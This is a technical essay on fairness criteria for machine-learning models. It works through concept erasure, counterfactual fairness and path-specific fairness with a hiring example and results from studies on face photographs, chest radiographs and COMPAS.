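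Nonlinear predictors can also recover a group that is linearly guarded. For example, one group's activations might be split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), but the product of the two entries is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar arrangement to show that even an ordinary multiclass classifier can undo the erasure. If it sorts people into four categories, one per corner, the category reveals the group. They also prove that a yes-or-no classifier can't leak the group this way, but they assume that no thresholded linear predictor can recover it. Equal means don't ensure that, as the interview rates of 2.3 and 15.9 per cent show.

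In a deep network, the layers after the edit are nonlinear and may turn other differences between the groups into a difference in means. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to every layer in order and fits each edit to the activations produced after the earlier edits. They tested it on parts of speech, not on race or sex.

Deletion doesn't guarantee equalised odds either. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and tested how well a linear classifier identified people's professions. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the true positive rate (the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it), taking the root mean square across professions. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When they refitted the classifier to the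 erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose to 0.158. Classifiers that use the same erased representations can therefore have very different error gaps, so an employer who retrains the last layer after an erasure needs to measure the gap again.

### Mean erasure in the hiring example

After deleting *F*, the engineer applies LEACE to the pair (*Q*, *R*), from which the model computes the ablated score. The difference between the group means is *d* = (1, 2). The noise in *Q* and *R* is equally large and uncorrelated, so whitening doesn't change this direction, and

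*k = [(Q − 50.5) + 2(R − 1)] / 5*

The edit replaces *Q* with *Q − k* and *R* with *R − 2k*. The score becomes

*(Q − k) + 0.5(R − 2k) + 1 = Q + 0.5R + 1 − 2k = 0.6Q − 0.3R + 22*

Advantaged applicants average 0.6 × 51 − 0.3 × 2 + 22 = 52, and the others average 0.6 × 50 + 22 = 52, so the gap is 0. Because the noise also has the same normal distribution in both groups, the two score distributions are identical and the score meets demographic parity at every cut-off. In data without this shared noise distribution, only the averages would match.

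Among people with the same *Q*, however, the advantaged group now scores 0.6 points lower, because its neighbourhood index averages 2 points higher and each index point lowers the score by 0.3. The ablated score favoured that group by 1 point in the same comparison, so both scores violate equalised odds, in opposite directions.

The edit also gets some individuals' scores wrong. It doesn't receive the group label, so it treats a good neighbourhood as evidence of advantage. Suppose two applicants both have *Q* = 50. One is from the disadvantaged group and lives in a relatively good neighbourhood (*R* = 4), and the other is from the advantaged group and lives in a poor one (*R* = −2). The edit lowers the first applicant's score from 53 to 50.8 and raises the second's from 50 to 52.6.

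### Why closing one gap opens another

No choice of weights avoids this trade-off in the example. The groups differ by 1 point in qualification, so if a linear score gives *Q* a weight of *a*, its average gap is *a* plus the gap between equally qualified people in the two groups. If the average gap is 0, the gap at equal qualification must be −*a*.

| Score | Average gap | Part due to qualification | Gap at equal qualification |
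|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *Q* + 2*F* + 0.5*R* | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablated, *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-erased, 0.6*Q* − 0.3*R* + 22 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qualification only, *Q* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version for a yes-or-no task label *Y* and two groups. Let *β* be the difference between the groups in the share of people with *Y* = 1. Suppose that, among people with the same *Y*, a linear score has the same average in both groups, *m₁* when *Y* = 1 and *m₀* when *Y* = 0. The gap between the groups' overall average scores is then *β(m₁ − m₀)*. If the task label is associated with the group, so that *β* is not zero, and the score is informative about the task, so that *m₁* and *m₀* differ, then the gap is not zero and the representation can't be linearly guarded. An engineer must therefore give up equal overall averages,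 equal averages within each value of *Y*, or the linear signal about the task.

The conflict remains even when the eraser preserves more task information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that the edit must leave the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Because this preserves the task signal by design, it necessarily leaves group differences within at least one outcome. In the hiring example, with *Q* as the task, the edit would give a score of about 1.03*Q* − 0.52*R* plus a constant. Qualification counts for more than under LEACE, and the reverse gap at equal qualification grows from 0.6 to 1.03 points.

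He and colleagues instead use task-conditional LEACE, which measures how activations covary with group membership separately among people with *Y* = 1 and people with *Y* = 0, then removes both directions. Fitting the edit requires group and outcome labels for every person, but the result is a single linear formula that needs neither. On the data used for fitting, every linear score then has the same average in both groups within each outcome, while the overall gap that comes from the task remains. In the hiring example, with *Q* as the task, the corresponding edit would remove the separate influence of neighbourhood, so that applicants are ranked by *Q* alone.

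### Faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested both edits on CelebA, about 200,000 face photographs with labels such as "smiling". Of 100 attribute pairs chosen in advance, 85 had enough images in every combination. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other stood in for a sensitive attribute. They measured recoverability with the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is chance.

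After ordinary LEACE, a linear predictor trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5 for all four image models, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear predictors reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. Among images with the same task label, the best predictors also reached 0.86 to 0.90, so LEACE left more than 90 per cent of the recoverability above chance in place. Testing only linear predictors on the fitting data would not have revealed this.

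The association was much stronger in the hospital data. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest radiographs, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. "Treated" means that the patient has a tube, and the comparison images in the second and third rows show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

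| What the predictor detects | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Untreated collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

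LEACE did the most damage to the detection of treated patients. Tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, so equalising the average score of people with and without tubes pushed down the scores of patients who had both. The same compensation lowers the scores of equally qualified advantaged applicants by 0.6 points in the hiring example. Task-conditional LEACE avoided most of this damage and hid the tube about as well, though neither edit hid it from nonlinear predictors. On CelebA, task-conditional LEACE had an advantage only in the pairs with the strongest association. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

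### From privacy to fairness

The hospital in this study wants to share image data without revealing treatment history, and nobody is choosing between people, so applying the result to hiring is an inference. The proof applies to hiring because it holds for any yes-or-no task label and any two groups, and He and colleagues describe their target as the counterpart of equalised odds for representations. The measured losses are specific to the study, since they depend on the strength of the association and on the models used.

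Privacy also differs from fairness in what counts as harm. Any remaining way to infer the attribute is a privacy leak, but a remaining difference between groups matters for fairness if it changes decisions, and its direction matters too. An employer might regard 0.6 points against the advantaged group as a fault or as fair compensation for unequal schooling, and neither theorem determines which view is right.

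Conditioning on a task label is also different from permitting a causal path through qualification. Suppose *Y* is a manager's rating, and managers rate disadvantaged employees unfairly low. A score that reproduces those ratings exactly would still satisfy equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind. They prove that no criterion based only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and group, as theirs is, can distinguish between certain causal structures that people would judge differently.

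A score can also fail in the other direction. Suppose diligence raises *Q* and is equally common in both groups. Among applicants with the same *Q*, the disadvantaged ones will tend to be more diligent, because they reached that level from a lower starting point. A score that also rewards diligence directly will then favour them at equal *Q*, even though group membership affects the score only through qualification.

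### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

If a representation is fully independent of the group, no predictor of any kind can recover the group from it, and every decision computed from it alone meets demographic parity. The conflict with equalised odds remains. He and colleagues note that if a task is associated with the group, a fully independent score that is informative about the task must still differ between groups among people with the same outcome.

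Full independence is also hard to achieve. One approach maps the activations into a richer space of nonlinear features and erases group information linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this falls short because a predictor that is nonlinear in the new space can still predict the group. They instead train a series of encoders, each of which reduces a general measure of statistical dependence on the group, while trying to keep the useful information.

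Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a projection instead. They first apply a version of LEACE, then search for a smaller subspace in which the two groups have matching distributions, not just matching means. The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep. On biographies from 28 professions, a neural network initially identified gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for guessing. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced this to 55.9 per cent, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. With 50 dimensions, accuracy was 54.1 per cent for both gender and profession.

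Even then, the predicted professions did not meet demographic parity. Saillenfest and Lemberger added up the gaps between women and men in the share assigned to each profession. The total was 0.57 originally and 0.29 with 50 dimensions. At 0.29, someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess gender correctly about 57 per cent of the time in a pool with equal numbers of women and men. Near-chance performance by one trained predictor is therefore weak evidence of equal outcomes.

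Accuracy fell less on a dataset of tweets written in African-American or Standard American English, balanced by dialect and by sentiment. One of the methods that Saillenfest and Lemberger used for comparison reduced the parity gap on this dataset from 0.258 to 0.039, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8 to 73.9 per cent. The balance probably helped, because erasing dialect removes little information about sentiment when the two are unrelated.

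*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that reduces the loss of accuracy further. It trains an encoder to compress each activation into a code that is independent of the group, and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the code plus the group label. If the code is perfectly independent and the reconstruction is perfect, the code contains everything about the activation except the group. On BERT representations of biographies, the method kept about 74 per cent accuracy on professions when gender was recoverable about 56 per cent of the time. At a similar level of erasure, the method of Akbari and colleagues kept about 61 per cent with profession labels and 56 per cent without them.

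The theorem assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, and that the activation determines both. Simai and colleagues call the independence assumption "idealized", and training may not reach the perfect conditions. They also write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because an attribute can be entangled with content needed for the task.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information any perfect erasure can keep: *H(X | A)*, the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the group is known. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that none occurs in both groups. With two groups of equal size, the bound implies a loss of at least one bit. Even in a representation with hundreds of dimensions, that loss may matter, because the bound weights all information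 equally and the task may rely on the lost bit.

In the hiring example, the name reveals the group, so a perfect nonlinear eraser could recover the two noise terms, *Q* − 50 − *A* and *R* − 2*A*. These are independent of the group and measure how each applicant compares with their own group's average. If the employer ranked people by the first term, both groups would have identical score distributions, and an advantaged applicant would score 1 point below an equally qualified applicant from the other group.

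## Counterfactual fairness: would the decision change if the person had belonged to another group?

In the hiring example, mean erasure gives both groups the same distribution of scores. An applicant may still want to know whether she would have got the same score if she had belonged to the other group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turned this question into a formal criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

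### The definition

Write *A* for the person's group, *X* for everything else on record, and *Ŷ(a)* for the prediction that the model would make about this same person if her group were *a*. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every record *x*, every prediction *y* and every other group *a′*,

*Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)*

The calculation follows the three steps used earlier to move an applicant into the other group. Kusner and colleagues call them abduction (inferring her background causes), action (changing *A*) and prediction (recomputing everything downstream, including the model's output). The definition compares probabilities because several sets of background causes may fit one record.

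In the formula, the condition *X = x* records what we know about the person before the change of group. The features in *X*, such as schooling, address and work history, may all change as a result. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces the counterfactual as a change of race "while holding all the other attributes unchanged", but that describes a paired test. Kusner and colleagues treat experiments with names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it.

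### Fairness through unawareness

The simplest fairness rule, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, is that an algorithm must not explicitly use the protected attribute. The hiring model satisfies this rule even before *F* is deleted, because it never receives *A*. Deleting *F* extends the rule to the model's internals by removing its own estimate of the group.

Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show that withholding race can make a price unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sees only the colour of the car will overcharge that group. Suppose that preference for red is *X = A + U*, where *A* is race and *U* is aggressiveness. An insurer who also knows *A* can compute *X − A = U* and charge for aggressiveness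 alone, so the fair predictor here has to use race.

However, adding race to the inputs does not always solve the problem. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests, and heavier policing of some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. A regression on neighbourhood and race would reproduce both the effect of policing on arrests and the effect of race on where people live.

A safer method is to build the prediction only from things that group membership does not affect. In the hiring example, every recorded variable (*Q*, *R* and *N*) depends on the group, so only the noise terms are left. Kusner and colleagues faced the same problem when predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex had biased both the students' earlier grades and their admission test scores. So they predicted each of these from race and sex, and used only the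 residuals, the part that race and sex did not predict.

The root-mean-square error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 with the residuals. In data simulated from a fitted causal model, leaving race out did not make the predictions counterfactually fair with respect to race. Changing sex made little difference because sex hardly affected grades or test scores in that model. These results assume that the fitted model is correct.

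### The hiring example

The applicant from group 0 with *Q* = 53 and *R* = −2 would have had *Q* = 54, *R* = 0 and the other group's name.

| Score | Actual | In the other group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *Q* + 2*F* + 0.5*R* | 51 | 55 | 4 |
| Ablated, *Q* + 0.5*R* + 1 | 53 | 55 | 2 |
| Mean-erased, 0.6*Q* − 0.3*R* + 22 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Qualification only, *Q* | 53 | 54 | 1 |

The example's equations shift everybody by the same amount, so the last column holds for every applicant. With an interview cut-off of 52, the original model turns down 27.6 per cent of all disadvantaged applicants even though they would have got an interview in the other group. After *F* is deleted, the model passes the name-swap test perfectly, but this share only falls to 17.7 per cent. Mean erasure reduces it to zero.

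Scoring by qualification alone also fails counterfactual fairness, because it rules out any effect of group membership on the decision, including an effect through lower qualifications. An employer who considers that effect acceptable needs a path-specific criterion instead.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person's score with the score the same person would have received in the other group, so it can require different scores for two equally qualified people. A disadvantaged applicant with *Q* = 53 would have had 54 in the other group, and an advantaged applicant with the same *Q* would have had 52. Mean erasure favours disadvantaged applicants by 0.6 points over equally qualified advantaged ones, which is therefore compatible with the criterion.

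Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends this kind of result with the example of a student whose disability halves the time she can study. If she earns the same grade as a classmate without the disability, she would probably have done better without it, and a counterfactually fair predictor can account for that. Silva takes more seriously the criticism that the student's disadvantage will continue after admission, so she may still be less likely to graduate. Silva would have institutions share the burden of failure, for example by letting students transfer to a programme that suits them better. That policy seems reasonable, but it amounts to conceding that a counterfactually fair score can be a worse predictor of actual outcomes.

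### When mean erasure is enough

The mean-erased score is counterfactually fair in the example because three conditions hold. Let *x* be the vector of features the model uses, here (*Q*, *R*), and let *d* be the difference between the group means of *x*.

1. No confounding: nothing influences both group membership and the features. The difference *d* is then the average effect of group membership on the features.
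2. The same additive shift: moving from group 0 to group 1 adds the same vector *δ* to everyone's features. Without confounding, *δ = d*.
3. A linear readout: the edited score is *w · x + c*, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

Under these conditions, each of which is easy to break, changing a person's group changes her score by *w · δ*, which equals *w · d*. This is also the gap between the groups' average scores, which mean erasure sets to zero. In the example, *w* = (0.6, −0.3) and *d* = (1, 2), so *w · d* = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

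**Confounding.** Suppose group membership does not affect neighbourhood, and the two are correlated only because people from certain regions are more likely both to belong to group 1 and to live in good neighbourhoods. If the averages and spread stay the same, LEACE produces the same edited score. Changing an applicant's group now raises *Q* by 1 but does not change *R*, so her score rises by 0.6.

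Suppose membership of group 1 raises qualification by 2 points for half of people and does not change it for the rest, with the overall spread unchanged. The average effect is still 1 point, but the edited score now rises by 0.6 for the first half and falls by 0.6 for the rest. Kusner and colleagues reject criteria based on average effects because large effects in opposite directions can cancel.

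**Nonlinearity** can leave a person's score dependent on their group even after LEACE makes the group averages match. Suppose the network converts neighbourhood into a flag *G*, which is 1 if *R* is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and scores applicants by *Q* + 4*G*. Applying LEACE to *Q* and *G* changes the score to about 0.46*Q* − 3.78*G* plus a constant, which has the same average in both groups. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 raises *R* by 2, which takes 12 per cent of people over the threshold. Those people lose about 3.3 points, and the other 88 per cent gain about 0.46.

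The failure here comes from nonlinearity before the edit. If changing the group shifts everyone's activation by *d*, the number *k* in the LEACE formula rises by exactly 1, so the edit subtracts one more *d* and the edited activation stays the same. Later layers can then be nonlinear without changing the decision, provided they receive nothing that bypasses the edit.

A deep network is unlikely to meet all these conditions. A language model processes a résumé through many nonlinear layers. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, their résumé might list different schools, clubs and jobs, and those differences would vary from person to person. There is little reason to expect them all to add the same vector to the activations.

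If the groups differed only by a common, unconfounded shift, LEACE would leave their edited activations with identical distributions, and no predictor of any kind could identify group membership from them better than chance. In the face-photograph experiment by He, Li and colleagues, small neural networks could still recover the erased attributes, so at least one of these conditions failed. Chance-level prediction would not prove that the conditions hold, because we cannot tell from matching distributions what would have happened to each individual.

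### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if people's background causes are independent of their group. If changing the group never changes a prediction, the prediction depends only on the background causes. Independence means that these causes have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions do too.

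Auditors can use this result as a test without knowing the equations for *Q* or *R*. The ablated hiring score has an average gap of 2 points, so an auditor who accepts that there is no confounding can conclude that the score is not counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness is much weaker than their argument for the converse. They start with a predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define each person's background cause to be the prediction itself. The output then depends only on this "background cause", so changing the group makes no difference. They acknowledge that they chose this causal model themselves. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a cause, since a number computed from someone's record could have been different if the person had belonged to the other group.

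Silva seems clearly right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose an employer ranks disadvantaged applicants by the noise term in their qualification and advantaged applicants by the negative of that term. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the two groups have identical score distributions, so demographic parity holds at every cut-off. But an applicant who scores 3 in one group would have scored −3 in the other.

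Rosenblatt and Witter also want a fair score to preserve the original order of people within each group, which would rule out this employer. Silva has a counterexample that keeps the order, in which each person's score is the number of standard deviations they are above their own group's average. Whether this score is counterfactually fair depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the values that people would have in group 0 and in group 1. If *ρ* = 1, someone 2 standard deviations above average in one group would also be 2 above in the other, so the score is counterfactually fair. If *ρ* = 0.5, we should expect them to be only 1 above in the other group, so the score is not counterfactually fair. No data can reveal *ρ*, even from an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at random, because nobody is ever observed in both groups.

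This problem does not appear in the hiring example because each applicant is given the same noise in both groups, which assumes *ρ* = 1. The mean-erased score is counterfactually fair there mainly because of that assumption.

### What data can establish

Rho and colleagues calculate the range of answers consistent with the data instead of choosing one set of equations. They find causal graphs compatible with the data, discard those that contradict background knowledge, and sample causal models that fit the remaining graphs. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and counted any score above 5 out of 10 as high.

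The ranges are often wide. For women facing a misdemeanour charge with at most two prior offences, being a man would have raised the probability of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women facing a felony charge, also with at most two prior offences, the range is from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 31, so it is unclear whether being a man would have raised or lowered the probability.

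African-American defendants were about 25 points more likely to get a high score, but the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. Under this graph, the whole gap comes from common causes of race and criminal records, whose contribution is estimated at 23.5 to 27.7 points. A score can therefore be counterfactually fair under confounding and still be far from demographic parity.

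An effect of zero is hard to accept as a conclusion about COMPAS. Rho and colleagues' introductory diagram has an arrow from race to prior record, because a judge might treat the same act more strictly when the defendant is Black. If that arrow is real, the effect need not be zero. When it is uncertain which causal model is right, Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

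Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, weaken the criterion until data can test it. They sort people into strata by some measurement *S* and require that, within each stratum, changing the group leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

*Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | S = s) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | S = s)*

The requirement applies only to the whole population if *S* is the same for everyone, and becomes counterfactual fairness if *S* captures all the randomness behind the prediction. Silva's standardised score satisfies the population version for any *ρ*, but satisfies counterfactual fairness only when *ρ* = 1.

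When *S* accounts for all confounding and every group appears in every stratum of *S*, the condition holds if and only if predictions are independent of group within each stratum. An auditor can check this independence with ordinary data. The test is demographic parity when there is nothing to adjust for, and equalised odds when *S* is the true outcome. Deciding whether *S* is adequate still requires causal assumptions.

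Cotta and Maddison also propose a way to get such predictions without changing the activations. A language model rewrites the text to remove signs of the group, adds a randomly chosen group back in, and makes its prediction. It usually does this three times and takes a majority vote. The procedure reduced the differences within strata in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model, while the best instruction to be unbiased reduced them in 14. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all long superseded.

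The method's guarantee holds only if the model writes what the text would really have been if the person had belonged to the other group. Cotta and Maddison call this their strongest assumption. In small synthetic tasks where they could check individual cases, adding information to *S* generally brought the predictions closer to counterfactual fairness but never made them fully counterfactually fair.

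### Steering activations

Anderson and colleagues also use a language model to generate counterfactuals, but they use those counterfactuals to edit activations. Their predictor is TabPFN v2, a 12-layer transformer for tabular data. One dataset, UTICalc, covers 1,686 young children and has seven yes-or-no variables, including race, fever and history of urinary tract infection. The other covers 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data and records race, sex, age and three variables that count earlier offences.

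The flipped records change only race. For the generated records, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also revised other features, and Anderson and colleagues discarded any records that conflicted with a causal graph estimated from the data. They kept 271 of 398 for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS. This filter is weak protection against error because the graph was estimated under the assumptions of linear effects and no hidden confounders.

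They then took the difference between the layer-10 activations for the actual and altered records as a steering vector, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran. The total effect is the average absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for the two records. The table gives the changes at the strength they selected, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Steering vector from | Tested on | Total effect | Accuracy |
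|---|---|---|---|
| UTICalc, flipped | UTICalc | −0.154 | −0.055 |
| UTICalc, flipped | COMPAS | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| COMPAS, flipped | UTICalc | −0.125 | −0.010 |
| COMPAS, flipped | COMPAS | +0.165 | −0.025 |
| UTICalc, generated | UTICalc | −0.021 | 0 |
| UTICalc, generated | COMPAS | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| COMPAS, generated | UTICalc | −0.088 | 0 |
| COMPAS, generated | COMPAS | −0.046 | −0.006 |

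The total effect fell in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth it rose, after declining slightly up to a strength of about 40. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the flipped records left features correlated with race unchanged. Only three of the accuracy losses were statistically significant: both losses for the flipped UTICalc vector, and the loss of 0.020 for the generated UTICalc vector on COMPAS.

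For flipped records, the total effect is just the result of a paired test. Only the generated records are an attempt at the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define, and the reductions were smaller for those records.

Even the reductions are hard to interpret, because steering differs from deletion. Deletion gives everyone the same value along the feature, whereas steering, as the formula is written, adds the same vector to both runs and so preserves the difference between them at that layer. If the rest of the calculation were linear, steering would leave the gap in the output unchanged.

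Any reduction must therefore come from later nonlinear steps, such as the conversion of scores into probabilities. Suppose the two records have log-odds of 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 50 and 73 per cent. Adding 3 to both log-odds raises the probabilities to 95 and 98 per cent. The gap in probability falls from 23 points to 3, but race affects the underlying score as much as before. Comparing the gap in log-odds before and after steering would show how much of the improvement comes from this conversion.

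The strength of the edit is also unclear. According to the text, the steering vector is rescaled to length one, but the steering equation uses the unscaled vector, so the chosen strength of 75 could multiply either one.

The "indirect" effect in this study runs through layer 10, not through a social mediator such as education. The flipped records differ from the originals only in race, so none of the effect, whatever its size, can pass through a correlated feature.

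### Can we change someone's race and keep the person?

Counterfactual fairness assumes that it makes sense to change a person's group while holding her background causes fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that for race it does not. In her view, racial categories consist of social relations built up through slavery, segregation and immigration law, and the signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two applicants cannot be identical except for race, even in principle. Auditors can easily send out matching applications with different names, but she argues that such experiments reduce race to signs such as names or skin colour. If she is right, an internal feature found by contrasting names and pronouns captures those signs and little of what makes racial discrimination wrong.

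In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the argument at causal graphs, which assume modularity, meaning that we can change one causal mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without them. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means as a social category. A graph of university admissions with an arrow from sex to choice of department therefore treats part of the category as its effect. They propose first mapping what constitutes the category, then arguing about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

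Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Silva more bluntly calls the inference from "race is complex" to "race cannot be a cause" an "old favorite zombie".

According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), other defenders change what is manipulated. Greiner and Rubin manipulate the decision-maker's perception of race, Sen and Wasow the separate components of race, and Weinberger its signals. These proposals make the experiment well defined but narrow the question. In the hiring example, changing the perceived group through the name moves the original score by 1 point, whereas the full counterfactual moves it by 4.

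Mossé and colleagues offer a different solution. They treat race as a high-level description of lower-level attributes and relations, and argue that such a description can still pick out a cause. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, it does so because the thing is red, even though nobody can change the colour from red to blue and keep it crimson. Similarly, changing someone's race means changing whatever constitutes it, and the modeller has to state what that is.

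This reply works better for counterfactual fairness than for criteria that separate one causal route from another. Whether an applicant's neighbourhood is an effect of her group or part of belonging to it, the neighbourhood changes when the group changes, and the original score moves by 4 points. But separating the routes requires supposing that the group changes while the neighbourhood stays the same, which makes no sense if neighbourhood is part of the group.

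The objection still counts against the abduction step. The calculation assumes that an applicant whose qualification is 3 points above her group's average would also have been 3 points above average in the other group. If that level was harder to reach in her own group, the same talent and effort might have taken her further in the other one. Mossé and colleagues accept that their framework leaves such choices of comparison to moral and empirical argument.

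## Path-specific fairness: which routes from group to decision are acceptable?

Ranking applicants by qualification alone fails counterfactual fairness, but an employer may want to defend that ranking by arguing that qualifications matter for the job and that names and addresses played no part. Path-specific fairness can accommodate this defence because it divides the causal routes from group to decision into permitted and forbidden ones, and requires only that the forbidden routes have no effect.

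### Nested counterfactuals

To isolate one route, an analyst has to suppose that a person's group changes along that route but stays the same along the others. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, write this as a nested counterfactual, *Ŷ(a, M(a′))*. It is the decision a person would receive if her group were *a* but a mediator *M* had the value it would have if her group were *a′*. They give the example of smoking, which affects health through both nicotine and smoke. A non-smoker who wears a nicotine patch is exposed to the nicotine but not the smoke.

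Changing the group from 0 to 1 then has two average effects, where *E* is an average over people:

*natural direct effect = E[Ŷ(1, M(0))] − E[Ŷ(0, M(0))]*

*natural indirect effect = E[Ŷ(1, M(1))] − E[Ŷ(1, M(0))]*

The direct effect is the result of changing the group while holding the mediators fixed. The indirect effect comes from changing the mediators as they would change with the group, and together the two make up the total effect. Nabi and Shpitser see the direct effect in a 1996 opinion in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

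The hiring model has no direct effect in this strict sense. It never receives *A*, so all 4 points of its gap run through the mediators *Q*, *R* and *N*. Telling them apart takes a path-specific effect, in which variables on the chosen routes respond as if the group were 1 and all the others respond as if it were 0. If the employer permits qualification and forbids name and neighbourhood, the two effects are

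*forbidden effect = E[Ŷ(Q(0), R(1), N(1))] − E[Ŷ(Q(0), R(0), N(0))]*

*permitted effect = E[Ŷ(Q(1), R(1), N(1))] − E[Ŷ(Q(0), R(1), N(1))]*

Here *Q(0)* is the qualification a person would have in group 0, and so on. In the middle column below, the earlier applicant from group 0 (*Q* = 53, *R* = −2) has the other group's name and a neighbourhood index of 0, but her qualification stays at 53.

| Score | Actual record | Name and neighbourhood changed | Everything changed | Forbidden effect | Permitted effect |
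|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 54 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| Ablated | 53 | 54 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-erased | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qualification only | 53 | 53 | 54 | 0 | 1 |

The effects are the same for every applicant. Deleting *F* cuts the forbidden effect from 3 points to 1, but only the score based on qualification alone meets path-specific fairness.

The forbidden effects also equal the gaps between equally qualified members of the two groups. The effects and gaps would differ if the score also gave weight to a cause of qualification, such as diligence.

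Calculating path-specific effects from data requires assumptions, above all that no unrecorded cause influences both a mediator and the decision. An automated model makes this partly easier because an auditor can run it on any record and see the score, but how group membership changes the records remains uncertain. When the data don't determine an effect, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing cause, calculating bounds on the effect, or constraining a larger set of routes whose combined effect the data do determine. The last option works only if all of those routes affect the decision in the same direction, since otherwise their effects can cancel. They object to removing arrows from the graph until the effect becomes calculable, which they call "redefining success".

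### Who decides, and on what grounds

Anyone applying path-specific fairness must first decide which routes to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a "domain specific issue". For example, a fitness test may be a reasonable requirement for construction workers but not for accountants, so the route from gender through the test to the hiring decision would be acceptable only for the construction job. They would also forbid a construction agency from letting gender affect hiring through an applicant's number of children.

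People usually permit a route because it is relevant to the job. How the mediator came to differ between groups also matters, and people disagree about even standard examples. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, largely because women applied to departments with lower admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the effect of sex through choice of department as not unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, write only that it might be acceptable, and in their model, societal pressures cause the difference in choices.

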